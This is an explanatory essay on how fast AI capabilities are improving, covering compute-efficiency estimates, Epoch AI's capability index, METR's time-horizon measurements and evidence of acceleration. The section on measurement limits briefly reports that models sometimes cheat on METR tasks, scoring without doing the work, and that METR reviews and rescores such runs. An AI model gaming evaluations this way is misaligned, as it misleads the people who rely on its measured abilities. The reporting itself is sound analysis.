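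The low estimate in the top row has a known bias. Newer models tend to use both more computation and better methods, so a comparison across all models attributes some of the gains from better methods to computation. That makes k too high and the fall too small. The figure of 3 that Genewein and colleagues used for algorithmic progress is at this end of the range.

In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, estimated that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Comparing models directly can easily produce figures this large. Ho and colleagues identified the first model in each of ten bands of capability, then looked for later models in the band that needed less computation. Four of the ten bands gave a factor of 20 or more a year, but each result rested on at most 12 models, and they trusted this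 method less than their main one. They point out that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply that the computation needed falls by a factor of 244 million each year.

The estimates also differ because it is easier to match an existing model than to be the first to reach its level. A developer that wants to match a two-year-old model can copy published methods and train on the answers of stronger models, a technique called distillation. The developer's total doesn't include the computation used to build those stronger models. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, though including them changed their main estimate only from 6 to 5. Companies rarely disclose distillation, so some distilled models may remain in the data.

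This evidence suggests that the computation needed falls several-fold a year, but it doesn't favor a factor of 6 much over 3 or 10. The reduction may also vary with the size of the training run, but Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this. If new methods help most in the largest runs, an estimate from small models will be too low for frontier models.

### Does a point always mean the same amount?

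The broadest objection to capability indexes is that capability has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares this to a mathematics test on which one person gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4. The first person is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to say 50% better. We can rank the two people from their scores, but we learn very little about the size of the gap between them. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes the same point about a model that solves half of FrontierMath and one that solves a third.

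Benchmark scores can be turned into a rate only if equal gains in score represent equal improvement. If going from 130 to 140 is a different amount of improvement from going from 140 to 150, a straight line on the chart doesn't show steady progress and a bend doesn't show acceleration. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

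Lewis answers that the equal steps come from the choice of a logistic curve. With a slope of 1, that curve counts a gain from 27% to 50% as one unit and a gain from 50% to 88% as two, on every benchmark. A different curve would give different distances. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic curve, so the data don't show which is right.

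Lewis accepts that another reasonable curve would change the distance between particular models but leave the broad picture much the same. Even replacing every model's ECI with its rank gives a similar chart, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97.

He is more worried that researchers design benchmarks for the models of their day. If progress were slowing while new benchmarks picked up ever finer differences between models, scores could keep rising quickly and hide the slowdown. The method can correct for a steeper slope, but only by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of exactly the same shape. Without that assumption, the data determine little more than the order of the models.

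Psychologists have met this problem when joining easy tests for young children to hard ones for older children. Depending on the method they use, children's learning seems to speed up or slow down with age. Those tests may have hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers, whereas the ECI has a few dozen benchmarks and a few hundred models, most of which have been scored on only a minority of the benchmarks.

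This worry matters most for 2024, when the index starts to rise faster. Many new benchmarks appeared from that year on, mainly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The first reasoning models, which are especially good at these tasks, arrived at about the same time. Lewis found that the slopes of the newer benchmarks were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. If the tests shifted towards the new models' strengths, the index would exaggerate how much general capability had grown. He suspects that the time horizon has the same problem, because its longer tasks may separate models more sharply than its short ones.

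Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. The slopes would look the same if the new benchmarks distinguished better between models and the method had corrected for that. Old benchmarks might also have shallow slopes only because most models tested on them scored close to the maximum. So he has shown only that the 2024 bend could be an artefact of the tests.

### What the choice of benchmarks does

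Ho and colleagues checked how much their rate depends on particular benchmarks by re-estimating it 100 times, each time leaving out a random share of the benchmarks. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, close to the original estimate, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend does not depend on a handful of benchmarks.

They also compared benchmarks that AI companies report in their own publications with benchmarks that the companies ignore. If companies trained their models for the benchmarks they report, the models should look better on those. The reported benchmarks did make models look better, by 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress. But random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so this is weak evidence of a real effect.

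Neither check can reveal a bias that all the benchmarks share. If a collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, dropping a third of it leaves a smaller collection with the same bias. Nearly all the benchmarks also favour clearly defined tasks, and dropping some of them doesn't remove that bias either.

The weights are also somewhat arbitrary. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, even if the models stayed the same. The estimated difficulty of the newest tests is probably too high at first, because hardly any model has scored well on them yet.

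Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model that scores 160 overall. These scores can show that a particular model is unusually strong in one subject, but they show little about long-run differences between subjects, such as whether mathematics is improving faster than coding. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales all of them to rise at the same pace as the general index.

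### Which claims survive a change of scale

If the best model scores 130, 140, 150 and 160 in four successive years, the top score rises by a constant 10 points a year. Replacing each score with a number that doubles for every 10 points gives 1, 2, 4 and 8. The models and their order are unchanged, but the yearly gain now doubles each year. Real measures differ in the same way. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, so steady progress on the index looks like exponential growth when measured in hours.

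Some claims hold on both scales and others don't. The table separates changes to a scale's zero or unit, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, from changes that keep only the order of the models.

| Claim | Holds with a new zero or unit? | Holds on any scale with the same order? |
|---|---|---|
| One model is more capable than another | Yes | Yes |
| A company matched a rival's model seven months later | Yes | Yes |
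| A given capability takes less computation than last year | Yes | Yes |
| Progress in one period was twice as fast as in another | Yes | No |
| Progress has been steady | Yes | No |
| One model is 10% more capable than another | No | No |

Claims about months and computation don't depend on the number assigned to a capability level, because they describe when a model reached a fixed level or how much computation it needed. This is an advantage of directly comparing models of equal capability, though the data for doing so are poor. The estimate of 6 times a year is less secure in this respect, because its formula relies on the assumption that capability is linear in the logarithm of computation.

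A sharp bend is harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a gradual curve. Any smooth change of scale stretches the scores just below and just above the bend by nearly the same factor, so the ratio between the two rates hardly changes. But researchers measure each rate over a year or more, and the stretching can differ a lot over that range. And if different benchmarks cover the levels below and above the bend, as Lewis suspects for 2024, the scale may have a kink there.

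Results from companies behind the frontier can help show whether a bend in the trend comes from the benchmark's scale or from a new method. A kink in the scale occurs at a particular score, so a company a year behind should show the bend about a year later. A new method that spreads quickly through the industry should bend every company's trend at about the same date, but at different scores. This check fails if the companies that are behind also adopt the new method a year late.

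Another option is not to use a single scale. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking particular milestones, comparing the outputs of old and new models side by side, or measuring quantities such as usage and what people will pay. Lewis also thinks money is perhaps the least bad measure, since its unit has meaning outside the tests. But revenue depends on prices, products and habits as well as on capability, and it can lag well behind what the models can do.

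## What does the length of tasks AI can complete say about the rate?

METR measures AI models in units of time, which, like money, has a meaning outside the tests. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, though many people mistake it for how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes new results.

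### How METR finds a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script from a list of four files, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and converting data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. A 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours. Software scores all the tasks.

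METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. For 21 tasks without such times, the researchers estimated the length. Each model then attempted every task about eight times.

For each model, METR fits a curve that links the chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

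chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The ECI uses the same S-shaped curve, but METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take people rather than by models' scores, so its results are in minutes and hours.

The chance of success is 50% when t equals h. It is 80% when the task is shorter than h by a factor of 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A fivefold difference implies a β of about 0.86, and a model with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes would then perform as follows:

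| Task length | 4 minutes | 20 minutes | 100 minutes | 500 minutes | 2,500 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% |

The success rate falls slowly on this curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the simpler possibility that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. The model's 80% horizon would then be about a third of its 50% horizon, and it would complete only 3% of the 500-minute tasks in the example.

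The curve is shallow partly because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From horizons to a doubling time

To measure the rate, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the line's slope. For example, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. That is a 61-fold increase, or 5.9 doublings, in 29 months, which is one doubling every 4.9 months. Fitting a line to many models, rather than comparing two, makes the result depend less on the first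 and last.

Kwa and colleagues started with GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds in 2019. From then until early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240), and the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. They also read 63 failed runs to see what had changed. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. The later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, though it gave up too early twice as often as GPT-4.

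In January 2026, METR released a new version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). It has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The table shows the main results from GPT-4 onwards. The first five rows come from the January release. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May.

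| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
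| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | not reliable |

The doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. These are METR's estimates from January 2026, with the yearly growth that each one implies:

| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth on Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
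| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The later periods have shorter doubling times, which suggests that growth has sped up. But the estimate for the period since 2024 is based on few models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it.

The table also shows how much the measured rate depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the new tasks raised the rate by about a quarter, even though the models themselves had not changed. The rate rose because the new tasks lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

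In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. METR's post *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The rate changes less than the horizons do. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are 6.5 doublings apart, so the cut would lengthen the doubling time between them by only about 5%.

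On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks. According to The Information's account of the results, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). This is slower than the January estimate for models since 2024 but still almost twice as fast as the original estimate of seven months.

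### Errors that change the level and errors that change the rate

METR's measurements of how long people take to complete its tasks are a weak point. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR used unrealistic tasks and timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers, and he concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing of substance. The sample was indeed small, with 286 successful human attempts on the longer tasks in the original study, or roughly three per task.

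An error in the human times doesn't necessarily affect the rate. If METR's professionals took twice as long as typical ones on every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises the estimates for all models together.

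Witkin's criticism applies to the rate if the error differs between short tasks and long ones. Kwa and colleagues found such a case when they repeated their analysis on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. Engineers estimated the lengths of its tasks, and they underestimated how long METR's contractors would take, especially on the easiest tasks. This made older models look weaker than they were, and probably explains part of why the doubling time was only about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

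The same problem could arise at the top of METR's range. In Time Horizon 1.1, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. A rise in the time horizon from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in about three years is 8.1 doublings, or one every four and a half months. If the estimates for the longest tasks were double the true times, one of those doublings wouldn't be real, and the true doubling time would be about five months. That error would be noticeable but wouldn't change the general picture.

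Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor may also not always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with 26 AI models and estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons have grown tenfold.

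This affects estimates that start in 2023 or 2024, when the best models were crossing the flat part. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and o1 reached about 40 minutes that December. The flat part made some of that eightfold increase easy, but growth stayed fast above it. By Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 40 minutes with o1 to 3 hours with GPT-5, doubling every 3.7 months.

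### Where the measurement runs out

METR can only measure a model's horizon if the model fails at enough tasks. As models improve, even the hardest tasks stop being hard for them, so the upper limit of the estimate becomes very uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is consistent with anything from a slight decline since Claude Opus 4.5 to a twelvefold improvement. METR's David Rein wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

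The 80% horizon gives some reason to suspect noise. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, it found a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon was almost 11 times the 80% horizon, about twice the ratio Kwa and colleagues had found for earlier models. Older models had about the same 80% horizon. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January release, noted that Claude Opus 4.6 looked extraordinary on the 50% chart but was roughly on the existing trend line on the 80% chart.

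Another possibility is that models really were improving faster on long tasks than they were becoming reliable on short ones. In that case there would be two rates, and the one to use would depend on how serious a failure is. If the 50% results were just noise, better tests would bring them back towards the earlier trend.

Since May 2026, METR's chart has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Researchers who fit trends to the data may leave out models above that limit, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does. This avoids bad data, but it also excludes the newest models, so the estimated rate could miss a recent change.

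Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. Models sometimes get a high score without doing the task, so METR has people review suspicious runs and rescore them. Suppose a model attempts a ten-hour task six times, succeeds three times without cheating, cheats twice and fails once. Its success rate is 83% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure and 75% if METR discards those runs. There are few tasks near the top of the range, so this choice can change the horizon a great deal there. In June 2026, METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and didn't consider them robust.

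AI companies could also raise their models' time horizons by training for the test, without breaking any rules. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most tasks between one minute and 16 hours come from a collection with published descriptions, and that the original version of the test had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the models of late 2025. Many of these were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, which companies want their models to be good at anyway. If a company bought training data for these subjects, its models' horizons would lengthen, and the measured rate of progress would exceed the rate at which general ability improved. The new long tasks help with the test's ceiling, but this problem will return whenever a few tasks determine the result.

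### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Discussing the 2025 time horizons, Epoch AI asked why billions of people were still writing their own emails, which rarely take an hour, if AI models could do most hour-long tasks. Part of the reason is that some people weren't making full use of the models, but METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are also much tidier than ordinary work.

Two AI companies have published data on how their models do at such work. In September 2026, OpenAI released monthly success rates, from January to July, for tasks of different lengths that its own staff gave to its models. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model. OpenAI then published a longer series in November, using a revised method. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that the best-known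 charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

The 16 minutes is higher than OpenAI's own figure because Naam allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools the models used. Even so, he finds that projections from benchmarks are 33 times too high for OpenAI (implying a projection of about nine hours) and 41 times too high for Google (about six hours).

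Naam got these projections by converting scores on the ECI into horizons. Among the models METR had tested, a gain of about five ECI points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon:

projected horizon = known horizon × 2^(ECI points gained ÷ 5)

Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours. By this rule, a model five points higher on the index would have a horizon of about eight hours, and one ten points higher would have about 16. If the index rises by 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months.

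The rule is useful because the ECI covers models that METR hasn't tested or can't measure reliably. But it is only a correlation, and an error of only three points in the index changes the projected horizon by a factor of about 1.5. The ECI now also includes METR's horizon among its benchmarks, so part of the correlation comes from that overlap.

None of this comes close to explaining a 33-fold gap. The index would have to be wrong by about 25 points, roughly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. There is also some evidence that such projections are accurate for METR's kind of task. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, and the estimate in METR's November update was reportedly about a working week. Naam accepts that the charts may be right about the benchmark, but he disputes how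 much the benchmark shows about real work.

### How much of the gap is real?

Part of the gap comes from measuring different people. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, much like a freelancer or a new employee. Someone who knows the project well can be far quicker. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

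If the lengths in OpenAI's data reflect how long its own researchers would need, the same correction applies, and dividing the 33-fold gap by 5 to 18 leaves a gap of about 2- to 7-fold. Naam knows about this difference and cites a figure of up to ten times, which would leave a gap of about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. So his comparison still shows a shortfall, but a much smaller one than his headline number. A manager deciding whether to give a job to an experienced employee or to an AI model should care about the employee's time, though, and for that purpose the 16 minutes is more accurate.

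Bad requests can also have a large effect on the measured horizon. If 10% of the tasks are impossible because their instructions make no sense, a model has to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.86, as in the earlier example, that cuts its measured 80% horizon by more than half. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model could never do better than 80%. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and he argues that uncertainty about its size doesn't change his overall conclusions much. Still, the 80% horizon is a fragile measure for ordinary office requests, since nobody has checked in advance that they can be done.

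If the gap between the benchmark and real work stays the same size, both are improving at the same rate. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, real work would follow the benchmark with a delay of about 20 months. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing, on the grounds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If the horizon for real work doubled every eight months and the benchmark horizon every four, the gap would double every eight months, and today's benchmark results would become steadily less useful as a guide to later work.

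Four months is a short time for such a conclusion. The benchmark trend predicts only about one doubling over that period, and a change in what people ask for could hide it. Employees who find that a model handles simple 20-minute jobs will probably start giving it harder 20-minute jobs, and its success rate at that length may then stay flat even though the model has improved. METR avoids this by giving every model the same tasks. Its data are therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving, at least at the kind of task METR uses, although OpenAI's data are better evidence of how well AI does real work.

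In 2025, Kwa and colleagues tested whether models improve more slowly on messy tasks. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a situation that changes while the model works. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on others of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. This is the best evidence that models can be worse at one kind of work without improving more slowly at it. However, software scored even the messiest tasks, so the comparison leaves out work that only a person can judge.

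### Work without an answer key

METR has since tried to measure AI on more open-ended research. In one 2026 study, it used money instead of hours as the measure. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI model and a person would achieve the same improvement. The model is cheaper than the person only below that budget. METR applied this measure to a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

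The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1% gain in speed took people roughly $2,500 worth of work, a figure METR considers very uncertain. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, although the contest's maintainer found many of the models' ideas unoriginal. AI clearly got better at this task, but a doubling time can't be calculated from a starting value of zero, so measuring a rate here will take at least one more generation of models.

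The November 2026 update also included work that METR's staff had to judge for themselves. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models struggled with them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

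Models improved on these tasks as well. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar was presumably lower than what METR's staff would actually use. Such ratings only rank the models, so they show that AI is improving at work that depends on judgment, but not whether it is improving as fast as on tasks that software can score. Progress may well be slower on work that depends on judgment, because it is harder to train models for. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these judgment-based tasks to remain hard to establish.

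## Has the rate of progress increased?

On the ECI, public AI models began to improve almost twice as fast in 2024. Several statistical tests support this, but they don't establish the exact date or the cause. It is harder to tell whether the rate rose again in late 2025. The main evidence for a second rise comes from Anthropic, and part of it concerns the company's unreleased models.

### The bend of 2024

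Epoch AI looked for a change in how fast the ECI rose between December 2021 and December 2025. The data cover 149 models, but the trend depends only on the 17 that raised the best score when they came out. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to those 17, and then a bent line made of two straight pieces that meet at a breakpoint. It tried 5,000 breakpoints and kept the one with the smallest squared errors.

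The best breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

A bent line can always fit at least as well as a straight one, because its two pieces can have the same slope. Epoch AI therefore compared them using the AIC and the BIC, two standard measures that penalize each extra parameter. The AIC favoured the bent line by 13.5 to 1, and the BIC, which has a larger penalty here, favoured it by 5.7 to 1. Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples of the frontier models, each with some models repeated and others missing. The bent line did better on the AIC in 90% of the samples and on the BIC in about 80%.

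| | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before the breakpoint | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Rate after the breakpoint | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Later rate ÷ earlier rate | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The ranges for the two rates don't overlap, so an increase is likely. Its size is much less certain, since the data are consistent with anything from a 30% rise to a tripling. The increase could have happened at any point in a 17-month period.

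METR's time horizons also show an increase in the rate of progress, of 40% in October 2024. An increase of that size would cut a doubling time of seven months to five. It is smaller and later than the increase on the ECI.

Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with smooth exponential growth, so this analysis cannot show whether progress sped up suddenly or gradually. Many of the scores from before 2023 are also very uncertain.

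### A bend, a jump or a curve

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took up the missing comparison with eight kinds of trend:

| Trend | What it implies about the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and other models | Constant for each group, with a possible jump between them |
| A straight or bent line, whichever fits better | Constant, or constant with one change |
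| A line with a logarithmic term | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | Rises at a pace that depends on the data |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite on a particular date |

Epoch AI fitted these trends to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML. It fitted each trend to the data up to a cutoff date, used it to predict later scores, then repeated this with later cutoffs. The first cutoff for the ECI was June 2024. Epoch AI judged the trends mainly by their average error over the six months after each cutoff. Prediction error is a better test than closeness to past data because a flexible curve can pass near every old point and still predict badly.

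Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI repeated the analysis with scores interpolated for every day, and with only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

On three of the four measures, there was strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. Across those three, using separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

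Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the data best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on work under such tight limits. But the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which could easily be too little to reveal an acceleration.

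The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. WeirdML is only one benchmark, but it gives some reason to doubt that the 2024 acceleration was equally strong for every kind of work.

Unlike the smooth curves, a pair of lines can jump. When OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, in September 2024, it scored 136.6 on the ECI. The best earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 130. According to Epoch AI, models without reasoning have improved by about 6 points a year, so o1-mini's gain was more than a year of progress at that rate. The bent line in the first analysis couldn't jump because its two pieces had to meet. It could only fit a sudden rise in September by getting steeper earlier, which may partly explain why the best breakpoint fell five months before the first reasoning model.

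Reasoning models are probably not the whole explanation, though. The best score for models without reasoning rose by only 1.4 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by another 10 points to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Their rate of improvement rose from 1.3 points a year to about 11, and the increase began before o1-mini came out. This comparison is uncertain because GPT-4's score could plausibly be as low as 121 or as high as 130. GPT-4 had also been a big advance on earlier models, and nearly a year passed before any other model beat it. Still, if the scores are roughly right, something besides reasoning sped up in spring 2024.

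Epoch AI acknowledges that the division isn't clean. At about the same time, developers began training models with much more reinforcement learning and letting them use more computation for each answer. Some models without visible reasoning probably benefited from the same changes in training.

The choice of trend matters most for forecasting. The pair of lines implies that reasoning models will keep improving at a constant rate, while exponential and hyperbolic curves imply that the rate will keep rising. Epoch AI dropped individual models from the data to see whether this changed which trend predicted best. For each of the three measures, several of the accelerating curves did about as well as the pair of lines. The data show fairly clearly that progress sped up, but not whether it was still speeding up in early 2026.

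### Public models since late 2025

More recent scores show little sign of another large increase in the industry's overall rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier advanced at a steady rate of about 14 points a year from September 2024 to summer 2026.

Since October 2025, the public frontier has risen somewhat faster than its earlier trend of 14 points a year, but much more slowly than double that rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3 that month. If the frontier had kept rising by 14 points a year, it would have reached about 160 by 9 June 2026, and at 28 points a year it would have reached 169. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the record that day at 162.5.

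Comparing only the first and last models of each period can also produce almost any answer from the same scores. The table shows the rate after GPT-5 Pro divided by the rate before it, for two start dates and two end dates.

| Start of the earlier period | Later period ends 9 June 2026 (18.2 points a year) | Later period ends 2 August 2026 (14.9 points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024, with o1-mini (12.8 points a year) | 1.4 | 1.2 |
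| December 2024, with o1 (9.5 points a year) | 1.9 | 1.6 |

No model beat Fable 5 between June and early August, so adding those eight weeks lowers the later rate by almost a fifth. Starting with o1 instead of o1-mini leaves out a 6-point jump and makes the earlier rate look much lower. Depending on the start and end points, someone could honestly report either a doubling or hardly any change. Epoch AI's line through all the record-setting models depends less on such choices.

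Detecting a change quickly is difficult because the scores are imprecise and good models come out at irregular intervals. In three months, the frontier rises by 3.75 points at a rate of 15 points a year, and by 7.5 points at a rate of 30. The difference is only slightly more than the error in a single score, since Fable 5's 90% range extends about 3 points to either side. After a year, the difference would be 15 points, which is large enough to see without statistics. In simulations by Epoch AI, a doubling of the rate took about three months to detect, but false alarms averaged 38%. A positive result that soon after a suspected change is therefore weak evidence until more models have come out.

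The time horizon gives a rough check. By the rule of thumb linking the two measures, if progress sped up from 15 to 30 ECI points a year, the time horizon's doubling time would fall from four months to two. In November 2026, METR's longer tasks reportedly gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, much closer to the four months expected if progress had stayed steady. But that figure may average over a longer period and so hide a recent change.

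### Anthropic's readings of its own index

Anthropic tracks its progress with the AECI, which includes scores for models that outsiders cannot test. Its results can differ from those of Epoch AI's ECI even for public models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of the difference. His best guess is that the AECI contains more coding and more agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself, while progress in difficult mathematics has more influence on the ECI.

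Anthropic reports its trend in system cards, the documents in which an AI company describes the tests it ran on a new model. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview gave two very different estimates, both quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about the card. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the rate rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

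| Reading | Rate compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview card, breakpoint at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 times |
| Mythos Preview card, breakpoint at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 times |
| Opus 5.5 card | at least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 card | about 1.7 times |
| METR's assessment | 1.9 times |

The last three rows are from autumn 2026. The readings for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 come from the cards, as reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

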